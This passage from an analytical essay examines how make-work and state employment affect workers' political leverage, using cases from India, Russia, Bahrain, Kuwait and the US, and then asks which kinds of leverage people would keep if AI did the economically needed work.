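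The seasonal pause could also weaken the effect on private wages. The government wanted the pause to leave farms enough workers at planting and harvest. Farmers need labour most at those times, so the option of a public job could then be especially useful to workers bargaining over pay. The loss may be modest, since people did most of the work under the old scheme in quieter months.

The government presented the law as an overhaul of a seriously flawed scheme. Officials had found projects that didn't exist, spending that didn't match progress, and machines doing work meant for people, according to a summary by C4S Courses, an exam-coaching company. The new law focuses on water, rural infrastructure, livelihoods and protection from disasters. Nair (2026), in *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework*, reports that village councils will map existing assets and plan projects around the gaps, instead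 of starting from the demand for work. This approach might produce more useful roads and ponds, and so less make-work, but it gives less weight to how many people need a job.

The government also set a minimum wage of 300 rupees a day, and the average official rate rose by about 10% to 327.4 rupees, according to *VB-G RAM G Act* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Congress slams Centre over Rs 300 daily wage under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reported that the opposition Congress party wanted a minimum of 375 rupees and called the new rate a snub to workers.

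Workers' groups objected to much more than the wage. In June 2026 the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha, a coalition of rural workers' organisations, demanded a halt to the new law. Nitnaware, in *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*, says the coalition alleged that officials were already restricting work, that wages were overdue, and that facial-recognition attendance checks were excluding people. Activists also claimed that states might pay nearly 90% of the cost of a full 125 days of work. They called a nationwide protest for 1 July, but the law took effect that day as planned.

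The early results are difficult to judge. By 24 September the scheme had 108.8 million active workers and had provided 316.9 million days of work, according to a government factsheet reported in Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). That is about three days per worker in 12 weeks, though many may not have asked for work during the rainy season. Pay averaged 283 rupees a day, below the official minimum of 300. This may be because workers paid by output can earn less than the daily rate.

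Mathrubhumi, a newspaper in the southern state of Kerala, reported in September that people there had received 15.5 million fewer days of work in the first five months of the financial year than in the same months of 2025. The new law was in force for only two of those months, so it can't be solely responsible. The fall fits the coalition's complaint that officials had begun to restrict work before the law took effect.

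Odisha Diary's *Viksit Bharat–G RAM G* (2026) shows that the new law was still in force in late October 2026. Its opponents could march, vote and lobby their state governments, some of which had their own reasons to dislike the cost. A strike would have given them little extra leverage, because the government would not have had to pay people for the days they stayed away from a public project.

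## What a state payroll does to votes and protest

People whose work could stop without much harm must rely mostly on political voice, and a government that pays their wages may be able to discourage them from using it. In Russia and several other authoritarian countries, public employees are less likely than other people to protest or to support democracy. In many democracies, however, public employees are unusually active in politics, so a state job alone can't be enough to keep people quiet.

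| Why public employees might speak up less | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of dismissal | People keep their opinions but avoid open opposition, especially if they have no other way to earn a living |
| Shared interest with the regime | People's opinions move towards the government after they take the job |
| Selection of loyal people | The people who get public jobs were more loyal to begin with |

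A single survey showing that public employees are less critical of the government would fit all of these explanations. The difference matters because stronger job protection could help people who are afraid but wouldn't change the minds of people who want the government to stay in power. If selection is the cause, the job may have no effect on anyone's politics.

### Who joined the Moscow protests

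In December 2011 Russia's ruling party, United Russia, won a parliamentary election amid widespread reports of fraud, and large protests followed in Moscow. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm*, studied who took part by comparing people surveyed at demonstrations with a sample of people in Moscow and the surrounding region. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers might compare people who have a disease with a sample of the general population. Only the surveys at the later protests, which covered about 1,130 people, asked about state employment.

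State employees were 38% less likely to protest than people who did not work for the state. Among middle-class people, meaning those with some higher education and a white-collar job, the gap was 26%, with a margin of error from 2% to 44%. Middle-class state employees were still about twice as likely to protest as people outside the middle class.

Rosenfeld estimates that another 90,000 people would have protested if the state's middle-class employees had turned out at the private-sector rate. This number is much less certain than the percentage gap. It is 1.88 million people multiplied by the difference between participation rates of 18.1% and 13.4%, and those rates imply a higher turnout in the region than even the opposition's crowd estimates do. The number falls to about 55,000 if participation is set to match the opposition's estimates, and to about 4,000 if it is based on police counts.

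These data give some support to fear of dismissal as an explanation. State employees were less likely to protest even when Rosenfeld controlled for ideology. Among middle-class state employees, protest participation rose sharply near retirement age, when people had a pension to fall back on, and was lowest among the youngest, who had the fewest alternatives.

The evidence on selection is mixed. If state employees protested less because of the kind of people who chose government work, those who chose it in the 1990s, when Russia was at least officially becoming more democratic, should have been more willing to protest than those who chose it under Vladimir Putin. They were only slightly more willing. Their share of the protesters was 87% of their share of the population, compared with 79% for those who joined in Putin's first two terms. The comparison is rough because Rosenfeld had to use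 people's ages to estimate when they joined.

### Whether the job changes people's minds

Surveys that follow people over time make it easier to tell whether state employment lowers support for democracy or attracts people who already support it less. Rosenfeld's *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2021) uses a Ukrainian survey that interviewed the same people in 2003, 2004 and 2007. Middle-class people's support for democracy fell after they joined the state sector, not before. In a separate survey of Russian undergraduates, those who planned to work for the state supported democracy as much as those heading for private firms.

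A broader comparison suggests that the effect depends on the kind of government. Rosenfeld (2020), in *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, used job histories from 27 post-communist countries and found that state careers reduced support for democracy under autocracy, especially among professionals. Rosenfeld also found that people hiding their real views from interviewers could not explain the result. Some state employees seem to come to share the regime's interests, perhaps because a new government could threaten their careers.

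There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Andrew Barnes, who reviewed *The Autocratic Middle Class* for Slavic Review, found the evidence convincing but noted that Rosenfeld writes about "state dependency" and not about private employees' dependence on their employers. Readers might wrongly conclude that private employees are free to speak. The Conversation's *Backing Putin* describes a study that also found differences between Russia's state and private middle classes, but they were not very large and had narrowed since the annexation of Crimea in 2014. In 2018, 48% of the Russian middle class worked for the state.

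### Activists who lost their jobs

Fear is easiest to see among people who had already opposed the authorities. McMann (2006), in *Economic Autonomy and Democracy*, describes a school director who founded a local branch of a political party in the former Soviet Union. Provincial authorities fired him three times between 1991 and 1997, and his wife asked him to leave politics so that he could feed the family. Other members faced similar harassment, and the branch shrank from 100 members to 12. He couldn't find a job beyond the reach of local officials, so he and the other leaders dissolved the branch, although the party was thriving elsewhere in the country.

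Selection and shared interest cannot explain why this man gave up. McMann argues that people consider whether they can earn a living without the state before they consider their political interests or resources. Someone might join one demonstration without weighing this, but years of activism carry a greater risk.

McMann studied two provinces in Russia and two in Kyrgyzstan, and conducted 252 interviews. The Kyrgyz provinces were poorer, yet Kyrgyzstan was the more democratic country, which McMann attributes to people's greater economic independence. The interviews give a good account of how officials punished activists, including by cutting off utilities and ending leases, which can also hurt people in private business. They don't show how much a given increase in independence would raise activism.

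Puchalska (2007), in a review of *Economic Autonomy and Democracy*, points out that nearly everyone who helped bring down communism worked for the state. Examples include the Soviet miners who struck in 1989 and Poland's Solidarity movement, which had about ten million members in 1981. Dependence on the state doesn't make opposition impossible. But these workers had advantages that the school director lacked, since they acted in very large numbers and many did work that the country needed.

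### Employers who bring out the vote

A government may want its employees to vote and to stay away from protests. In *Political Machines at Work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2014) studied how Russian employers helped get their employees to vote in the 2011 election. They surveyed managers at 922 firms and, separately, 1,600 adults, of whom 961 had jobs. About 24% of the firms had allowed political activity at work, such as handing out campaign material or endorsing a party.

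| Where the person worked | Share whose employer tried to influence whether they voted |
|---|---|
| Federal government | 37% |
| Regional or local government | 32% |
| State enterprise | 30% |
| Private enterprise | 22% |
| All employees | 25% |

Only 11% said their employer had tried to influence which party they chose. Turnout is easier to check than party choice, and an employer who expects most of the staff to support the government may only need to get them to the polls.

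People may not admit to an interviewer that their job depends on voting, so Frye and colleagues used a list experiment. They asked one random group how many of three things would affect their job security, benefits or income the next year: their performance at work, the Russian economy and trade with China. A second group got the same list plus their decision whether to vote. Nobody had to say which items they had counted. The first group counted 1.76 items on average and the second counted 1.91, which implies that about 15% of respondents thought voting would affect their job or income.

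Pressure was more common where workers had fewer alternatives. In towns dominated by a single company, 41% of workers reported pressure to vote, compared with 20% elsewhere. Firms that provided benefits such as housing or child care were also more likely to mobilise their staff. But firms that had trouble finding qualified workers were not clearly less likely to do so, so the evidence that a labour shortage protects workers is weaker.

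These results show that employers applied pressure, but not how many votes it changed. Workers who felt pressure reported higher turnout, but some would have voted anyway. A later study, *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout* (Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, 2019), gives more direct evidence on persuasion. People in Russia and Venezuela responded more strongly to hypothetical appeals to vote when they came from a boss than when they came from a party organiser.

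Private employers also do this in democracies. Hertel-Fernandez's *Turning Americans into Employee Voters* reports that, in an April 2015 national survey of American employees, 11% had heard from their employer only about registering or voting, and 13% about specific issues or candidates. These contacts are not necessarily threats. The Russian private firms give more reason to doubt that private employment guarantees independence, because many depended on the government for contracts or support and could pass its pressure on to their workers.

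### Jobs and political acceptance in Bahrain

A 2009 survey in Bahrain found that public jobs did not reliably win Shia citizens over to the government. Justin Gengler, a political scientist who studies public opinion in the Gulf, surveyed about 500 randomly chosen households to test whether Gulf governments can win political acceptance with jobs and benefits. If they can, the citizens who receive the most should be the most content. Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni, but most of its citizens are Shia. Gengler found that people's sect was a much better guide to their view of the government than their economic situation, and that Shia who were doing well often still opposed it.

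The government also seemed to give jobs to people it trusted. None of the Shia who told Gengler their occupation worked for the police or the armed forces, while a sizeable minority of Sunnis did. Anyone who simply compares public and private employees in Bahrain could therefore mistake the effect of selection for the effect of the job.

Mass protests broke out in February 2011, and some unions called a general strike. Public and private employers then dismissed more than 4,000 people, many of them accused of taking part. Most eventually got their jobs back, partly because of international pressure. The risk of dismissal had not prevented the protests, perhaps because many Shia saw protesting as a chance to change a system that excluded them.

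Gengler later used surveys from Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar to argue that citizens who worry more about security are more willing to defer to their rulers, even when they are disappointed with the economy. A ruler might then find it cheaper to exaggerate threats than to hire more people. In Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, Gengler and Jocelyn Sage Mitchell found that people's satisfaction with their finances depended less on how much they had than on whether they thought the country shared its wealth fairly. A make-work job might win a ruler little support if its holder thinks other people got better ones.

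### Relief workers in the Kentucky primary

Democracies have faced the same temptation. In 1938 Kentucky's governor, Albert "Happy" Chandler, challenged Alben Barkley, the US Senate majority leader and an ally of President Roosevelt, in the state's Democratic primary. Barkley's supporters had influence over jobs at the WPA, the federal work-relief programme, while Chandler controlled the state payroll.

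Thomas Stokes, a newspaper reporter, toured Kentucky and made 22 allegations about politics in the WPA, including that officials had pressed relief workers to support Barkley and collected campaign money from staff. Harry Hopkins, who ran the agency, accepted only two of the allegations. A Senate committee later condemned both campaigns for taking money from public employees. Barkley won by about 70,000 votes, but Roosevelt had also campaigned for him in person. Nobody knows how many votes the pressure changed.

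Congress responded with the Hatch Act, which Roosevelt signed in August 1939, less than a month after the WPA strikes began. The law made it a crime to offer or withhold federally funded jobs or relief in exchange for political support, or to ask people on relief for campaign contributions. It also barred most employees of the federal executive branch from taking an active part in political campaigns, even in their free time, and those who did would lose their jobs. Employees could still vote and express opinions. In 1940 Congress extended the restrictions to many state and local employees whose work received federal money.

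A ban on coercion alone would have been hard to enforce, because a coerced employee who hands out leaflets looks much like a willing one and may be afraid to complain. A ban on campaigning removes the need to tell them apart. It also gives employees a good excuse to refuse when a supervisor asks them to campaign.

The ban on campaigning by federal employees covered even those who wanted to campaign. George Poole, who operated a rolling machine at the Philadelphia mint, worked for a political party in his spare time. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the ban in his case by four votes to three, although his job had no influence on policy. The ban would also have applied if he had campaigned against the president. It protected individual employees from whoever controlled their employment, but made it harder for them to act together in elections, including those that could decide whether they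 kept their jobs.

Congress relaxed the Hatch Act in 1993. Most federal employees can now campaign off duty, although they still can't run in partisan elections. Congress kept the ban on using official authority to interfere with elections, which suggests it had come to think the law could prevent abuse while restricting employees' political freedom less.

### Public employees with a strong voice

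In 2024, 32.2% of American public employees belonged to a union, compared with 5.9% of private employees. Studies of American elections have generally found that government employees are more likely to vote, though this is partly because they tend to be older and better educated.

Self-interest seems to be part of the explanation. The political scientist Terry Moe studied school board elections in California, where teachers help choose their own employers. Teachers who lived in the district where they worked were much more likely to vote than teachers who lived in the same district but worked in another. Since both groups were teachers, education and a sense of civic duty can't easily explain the difference.

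These votes can affect pay. Political scientist Sarah Anzia compared American school districts that held elections on the same day as national elections with districts that held them at other times, when turnout is lower and organised teachers make up a larger share of voters. Districts with separate elections paid experienced teachers about 3% more.

The teachers had as much reason as Russian state employees to care about who ran their employer. But they could oppose a school board openly, and a new board might give them a raise, so depending on public money made them more politically active. Kuwait's public employees similarly used parliament to protect their pay while the country had one. In both places, public employees had a common interest in the payroll, but their interests did not necessarily match those of the people in charge of it.

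### What protects someone who speaks out

A simple calculation helps to explain why similar jobs can have such different effects:

**expected cost of speaking out = p × d × (w − b)**

Here p is the chance that the employer finds out, d is the chance that it then dismisses the worker, w is the monthly wage and b is the worker's monthly income if dismissed. Suppose p is 0.4, d is 0.5 and a public job pays 150 a month. Speaking out then has an expected cost of 10 a month if the worker could earn 100 elsewhere, and 26 if the only alternative is a benefit of 20. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out arrest and violence, which may matter more in a dictatorship.

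A secret ballot lowers p, but only for voting. Frye and colleagues cite research on Chile by Baland and Robinson, who found that landlords could deliver their tenants' votes until secret voting made the tenants hard to monitor. Voters also have to believe that their ballots are secret. In a survey after Russia's 2012 presidential election, 33% of workers thought their employer could find out how they had voted. Robinson and colleagues pointed out that secrecy also doesn't help people whose jobs depend on one patron winning.

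Protests and petitions are public, so people who take part need other protection. In Venezuela, the names of people who had signed petitions for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez became public. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues found that the signers' earnings then fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

Tenure lowers d if someone other than the patron enforces it. Since 1976 the US Supreme Court has barred officials from dismissing most public employees because of their party affiliation. Tenure meant much less in Kuwait, where the government could revoke an employee's citizenship and limit judges' power to intervene.

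Other employers raise b, as do pensions and benefits that officials can't cancel. This fits the higher turnout of older state employees at the Moscow protests and the greater pressure on workers in company towns. But another employer raises b only if it doesn't answer to the same officials, as McMann's school director discovered.

An independent union can lower d by making dismissal expensive for the employer. It can also pay for lawyers and give members a reason to vote for their own interests. Large numbers of workers have a similar effect even without a legal union, since a government can fire one school director more easily than ten million members of Solidarity. However, Solidarity's size did not protect it for long. The Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981 and banned the union the next year.

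Some of these protections don't depend on the value of the work. A ministry clerk with no tasks can have a secret ballot, tenure and a pension, just as a nurse can, but the clerk's union would lack hold-up power.

Even unions of needed workers can lose their legal protection. In 2011 Wisconsin's new governor, Scott Walker, proposed taking away most of the bargaining rights of the state's public employees, except police officers and firefighters. Tens of thousands of people protested at the state capitol and many teachers stayed away from work, but the legislature passed the law. Walker's opponents gathered enough signatures to force a recall election, which he won in June 2012.

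## Which kinds of leverage would survive AI doing the needed work

Wisconsin's teachers lost most of their bargaining rights even though the state still needed them in its classrooms. People whose work nobody needed would start from a weaker position, and some writers on AI expect nearly everyone to be in that position eventually. Their case relies heavily on the history of oil states, where governments already get by without most of their citizens' work.

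### The case that people would lose influence

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces people in both. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the paper argues that a less visible influence may matter more. These systems can't run without human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

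If AI took over the work, rulers and firms would no longer need people's labor, so they would have less reason to look after them. People would also be less able to put pressure on them, because strikes would cost employers less and people who earned less would have less to spend. Some firms and governments already profit from things that harm people, and AI could help them do so more effectively. Problems in one area would also spread to others. For example, a company that had replaced its workers could spend the extra profit on lobbying for laws that made further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose nearly all influence, and perhaps even the means to survive. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, if firms and governments kept choosing whatever worked best for them.

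For governments, the argument concerns their current reliance on people to pay taxes, staff the security forces, and apply the law as officials and judges. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for money and soldiers. Their example of governments that rely less on their citizens is rentier states, which need little tax from their people and can use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

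Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine draw a bleaker lesson from the same states in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power through votes or revolt. AI would remove the first reason, much as oil does. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil can run out and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

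Drago and Laine's own examples show that oil income doesn't determine how people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout that time. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such differences to how threatened each ruler felt. Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, did better than either country, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

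Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out conflict, such as the protest and political organising that might slow or reverse the process. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop gradual disempowerment. But they answer mostly by describing the pressures on firms and governments, and they say less about what an organised opposition could do, which depends on the leverage people would still have.

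### Strikes and rival employers

The historical cases contain six sources of leverage, and only some of them require anyone to need what people produce.

| Source of leverage | Does someone have to need people's work? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping production | Yes | No quick or cheap replacement |
| Rival employers | Yes | Employers who don't answer to the same officials |
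| Numbers and votes | No | Elections that can remove a government |
| Organisation | No | Freedom to meet, and something to threaten |
| Threat of unrest | No | A government that can't cheaply prevent it |
| Soldiers and officials | Yes, but only theirs | People in those posts who might refuse orders |

Dockworkers on the American west coast could close the ports because ships had no other way to unload. If machines could do all the work, an employer facing a strike would only have to pay to run them longer. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that this would leave people powerless even if they still had jobs. AI might run the farms, factories and lorries while people worked as chefs, brewers and fitness instructors. Those jobs could be pleasant and well paid, but a strike by fitness instructors wouldn't stop anything the government depended on.

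A possible objection is that most people in rich countries already do work of this kind and haven't lost their political rights. Borretti replies that office workers benefit from the power of drivers and dockworkers to shut down the economy, as the surplus staff of Kuwait Airways did from their essential colleagues. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but workers in the rest of it can still paralyse the country. Borretti admits that this reply is hard to test, because if it is right, we would see no change until AI has taken over the last essential jobs.

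Hold-up power could grow for a while if AI automated some tasks sooner than others, because the people doing the remaining tasks could stop far more production than they can now. But high pay for those people would give employers a good reason to automate their work next. Nottingham discusses this as "endogenous automation" in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* and finds it sobering. The groups best able to strike might therefore be among the first that employers tried to replace, as happened with Fleet Street's printers.

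Jobless people could still block machines physically, as protesters in Tunisia did when they closed a pipeline, but their success would depend on how well the government guarded its power lines and data centres.

Soviet workers could get easier conditions because other factories were short of staff and they could threaten to leave. This leverage disappears if no employer is short of staff. If wages also fell below subsistence, as Epoch AI fears, threatening to leave for another employer would give workers little leverage. A law could make firms compete for people they didn't need, as Saudi Arabia's hiring quotas do, but a government could repeal it.

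Dismissed workers would then have to live on savings, family or public support. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on public support, because a government that distributed most of the income would gain economic leverage over its citizens. A make-work job has the same drawback if the government both pays the wage and decides what support people would get without the job.

### Votes and organisation

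A vote counts the same whether or not anyone needs the voter's work. Kuwait's public employees relied on their votes when they used parliament to protect their pay. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, also relies on voting when it argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are the best evidence for this view. Borretti lists them as a possible reason disempowerment might not happen, since older people in Western countries have great political power even though many don't work.

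Voters might also react strongly to losing their jobs. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) predicts a populist backlash in the United States if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote when unemployment rises by one point. The backlash could reach well beyond the people who lost work, because voters judge the economy partly by how their friends and neighbours fare. The essay calls its threshold a guess and notes that the estimates come mostly from times when jobs and output fell together. Nobody knows how people would vote if unemployment rose during a boom.

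Kulveit and colleagues worry more about elections losing their effect than about governments abolishing them. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing law, until neither they nor the voters had much influence over the result. A government would also lose less by restricting people's rights if it no longer relied on their work or taxes. When Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, most Kuwaitis contributed little to government revenue, but the oil workers, who did contribute, didn't stop him either. Pensioners' influence is also an incomplete test of whether people would keep leverage once their work wasn't needed, because every country where pensioners have influence still needs the work of their children and grandchildren.

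Organisation makes other kinds of leverage more effective. The National Workshops gave the Paris unemployed leaders and regular meetings, although the work was nearly worthless. Borretti argues that a group has power only if it can coordinate and also has either work to withhold or the capacity for violence. Medieval peasants grew the food but were too poor and scattered to act together. After AGI, people might be in constant contact but have no work to withhold.

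Make-work could still be better than cash in this respect. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026) predicts that job losses from AI will make labour even harder to organise. A shared workplace would at least keep people in touch. They could use that contact to win elections, as California's teachers do when they vote for the school boards that employ them. If elections didn't matter, a union of make-work employees would have members and perhaps money, but no obvious way to pressure the government.

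### Unrest, soldiers and officials

Chinese state firms hired more men from ethnic minorities when officials expected unrest, and a government could have the same motive to provide jobs after AI had taken over production. It is unclear how long unrest would remain a serious threat.

Drago and Laine accept Eibl and Hertog's finding that fear of revolt led some autocrats to build welfare states, especially in Oman, but they give three reasons not to depend on that fear. The ruler still has no economic reason to invest in people. A ruler who made concessions can return to repression once the danger passes. And AI could help the government detect nearly every threat, while cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. Borretti imagines a government that assigns an AI analyst to each citizen.

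Governments already use simpler versions of this technology. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus system, which automatically detects restricted material online, helps officials suppress it and monitors the people who share it. The Israeli military has reportedly used facial recognition at checkpoints and on drone footage. These examples show that governments want automated surveillance and can build parts of it, but not that they can foresee most protests. A large crowd might also gather even if the police knew its plans.

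Citizens might also use AI to organise. *The Intelligence Curse* discusses new coordination technology that might let people steer society more deliberately, but Drago and Laine don't expect it to be ready before AI starts to replace workers.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, which Kulveit and colleagues say limits a government in two ways. It can't do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Officials and judges have similar discretion in how they apply a law.

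This protection has often failed. Soviet soldiers fired on the crowd in Novocherkassk, and in 1848 the Mobile Guard's young workers fought people from much the same class. It also does little for groups that the government keeps out of its forces, such as Bahrain's Shia. But even a brutal ruler has to keep a large number of armed people loyal, and many of them have civilian relatives.

AI could remove this limit as well. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials the government could control wouldn't build a rival power base, take bribes or object on principle. A government that had automated its economy but still used human police would resemble a present-day oil state. Every government so far has needed people for its economy, its policing or both.

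### What the wage would depend on

If nobody needs the output, the earlier wage formula reduces to b + β(s − b). The job is then worth keeping only if its political value, s, is greater than the worker's outside option, b.

The make-work employee in the first example had an outside option of 40, a half share of the surplus and a political value of 60, which gave a wage of 50. If other employers stop hiring and the outside option falls to 10, the wage falls to 35. The job is now easier for the government to justify, but the worker depends on it more, because losing it would cost the worker 25 instead of 10.

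A ruler gains political value from a worker's vote and from the worker's not causing trouble. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vote is worth 20 and avoiding trouble is worth 40, but automated policing could reduce the value of avoiding trouble to 8. The outside option is 10 throughout.

| Do elections matter? | Is policing automated? | Political value of the job | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
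| Yes | No | 60 | 35 |
| No | No | 40 | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | 28 | 19 |
| No | Yes | 8 | The job ends |

Votes matter most in the last two rows. While the government fears unrest, abolishing elections lowers the wage but doesn't eliminate the job. Once policing is automated, only elections make the job worth keeping. A ruler might also find that a cheque would win the same votes or prevent the same unrest, so even a high political value wouldn't guarantee that people received their income through a job.

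Surveillance could also give rulers a reason to keep the jobs. If the wage is 35, the outside option is 10 and a critic who is discovered has an even chance of dismissal, the expected cost of speaking out, calculated as before, is 5 when the employer discovers 40% of critics and 11.25 when it discovers 90%. A ruler who no longer feared a revolt might keep paying for make-work because the threat of dismissal kept people obedient. The jobs would then last, but the workers could not bargain over them.

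People might do better by acting while others still need their work. The west coast dockworkers gave up their work rules in exchange for pensions and guaranteed pay when they could still close the ports. Jedlička expects something similar on a larger scale, arguing that the expectation of advanced AI could provoke conflict and political change before the technology arrives. Making such a settlement last would be difficult, because the other side could promise a lifetime income and then break the promise once nobody could strike effectively, just as a politician who promises to pay for votes can refuse after winning.

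### What the Gulf comparison supports

The Gulf states also appear in optimistic accounts of AI. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, presents Qatar as a glimpse of the future. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, and citizens can retire at 50 with a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to put all of humanity in the position of Qatari citizens. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

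On income, the comparison is better than some critics of AI suggest. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". This is wrong about the two Gulf states. ESCWA's (the United Nations commission for the region) *3.3 million GCC nationals living in poverty* (2023) estimates that 13.6% of Saudi citizens and 10.1% of Omani citizens were poor. The Saudi rate had fallen from 18.2% in 2010. In Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates, the rate was below 2%. ESCWA's *Poverty in the GCC countries 2010–2021* had to use the commission's own poverty lines because the Gulf's statistical offices had not set any, but no reasonable adjustment to those lines would put most Saudi or Omani citizens in poverty.

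The mistake hides the more useful lesson that people in the Gulf can have a comfortable income but very little power. Kuwait revoked the nationality of tens of thousands of people while it continued to pay its public employees.

Bryn Barnard, an artist who taught for five years at an international school in Kuwait, gives a mixed account of daily life there in *Kuwait: a model for a world without work?* (2026). Barnard regards most government jobs as a way to transfer money to citizens, and mentions an employee who collected a salary for over a decade without showing up. The emir has forgiven citizens' debts at times of instability. Some of Barnard's students were unusually creative but couldn't organise their school bags, because maids had always done it for them. Others paid migrants to do their homework.

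Barnard also describes a thriving television industry and successful Kuwaiti artists, so an income without much work has given some people room to do something ambitious. One of the artists, the painter Shurooq Amin, has built an international career on work about Kuwait's political and religious scandals, but the authorities regularly shut down her exhibitions at home. Barnard's students came from families who sent their children to an international school and may not be typical, so the account is better evidence of what such a life can be like than of how common it is.

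The comparison has limits in both directions.

| | Gulf monarchies | A rich democracy where AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the needed work | Migrants and some citizens | Machines |
| Who staffs the army and ministries | People | Possibly machines |
| Protection from abroad | American forces defend several of them | Large countries mostly defend themselves |
| Main source of income | Oil, which may run out | AI, which can keep improving |
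| Who owns that source | Mostly the state | Mostly private companies |
| Political starting point | Monarchies with weak parliaments or none | Elections, courts, parties and unions |

The Gulf's reliance on migrants makes it a poor model in some ways. The Gulf Research Center's *Total population and percentage of nationals and non-nationals in GCC countries* shows that foreigners were 68.2% of Kuwait's population in 2021 but only 36.4% of Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia has nearly 22 million citizens and more poverty among them, so Qatar's generosity may depend partly on having few people to share the money with. AI might produce enough wealth to support larger populations as generously. But the Gulf's system also depends on giving citizens a share and migrants none. Irwin and colleagues point out that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and leading AI companies. People elsewhere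 might be in the migrants' position, except that nobody would need their work.

Foreign protection has spared Kuwait from having to choose between paying its citizens and keeping up with rivals, a choice other countries may face. Drago and Laine fear that a government that taxed AI to pay its citizens could fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. Kuwait, which Barnard describes as ringed by six American bases, can spend much of its income on salaries because it doesn't have to match a hostile neighbour's army by itself. A country without a protector might pay its citizens less, or it might value popular support more in case of war.

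The best reason for hope is the level of democracy a country starts with. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the obvious example. Its experience shows that a democracy can handle a large oil income, but not that it can do without its people's work, because Norway kept an ordinary working population that paid taxes and could strike.

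### Jobs as welfare and jobs that matter

Leicht's *AI & Jobs* sets out three views of what would happen to people after full automation. In the "thin veneer" view, democracy and welfare depend on leverage and would soon disappear without it. Government payments wouldn't preserve people's influence as consumers, because whoever made the payments could stop and spend the money on something else. Even a personal share of the world's computing power would be worth little if people couldn't defend their claim to it.

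The "deep utopia" view is that people will share once there is plenty to share. Leicht accepts that welfare spending has grown for a long time, even as small professional armies reduced the threat of violence from the general public. But Leicht doubts that cheap AI goods would make supporting everyone a trivial expense, since some prices stay high and people's idea of a good life changes.

Leicht prefers the "thick veneer" view, in which institutions and habits would keep the money flowing for some time, perhaps years, after full automation. But people support welfare partly because they work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help. If a small group of owners no longer shared those experiences, they might see everyone else as freeloaders. The United States cut its foreign aid even though the sums were small and the reported benefits large. People who lost support slowly would have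 no leverage to get it back, and might not notice the danger until it was too late.

This view also includes motives that the wage formula leaves out. Political value measures what a ruler gains from people's loyalty or quiet, but rulers and voters may also support people out of habit or a sense of fairness. Make-work could help preserve that sense of fairness if it let people feel they were still contributing, but it could weaken it if everyone knew the work was pointless.

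Leicht distinguishes two kinds of job that people might still have. Some would be little more than a "feel-good channel for welfare payments". Others would exist because customers strongly preferred a person, and could be a bottleneck in the economy and give workers a lot of leverage. Jobs that people keep only because machines are more useful elsewhere would fall between the two, depending on how expensive it would be to replace the worker.

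Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes the best economic case for jobs that depend on people preferring human work. Machines could multiply without limit, unlike human workers. As machine-made goods became plentiful, each additional one would be worth less to buyers, so even a mild preference for things made by people could keep labour's share of income high.

Workers could, however, earn a high share of income without having hold-up power. If diners will pay a great deal for a human pianist, the pianist can earn a good living, but if pianists went on strike, diners would lose only some pleasant evenings. Workers would have more leverage where people insisted on a human for something the whole country needed, such as judging criminal trials. Even then, their leverage would last only as long as the public or the law required a human.

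### The welfare state as a counterexample

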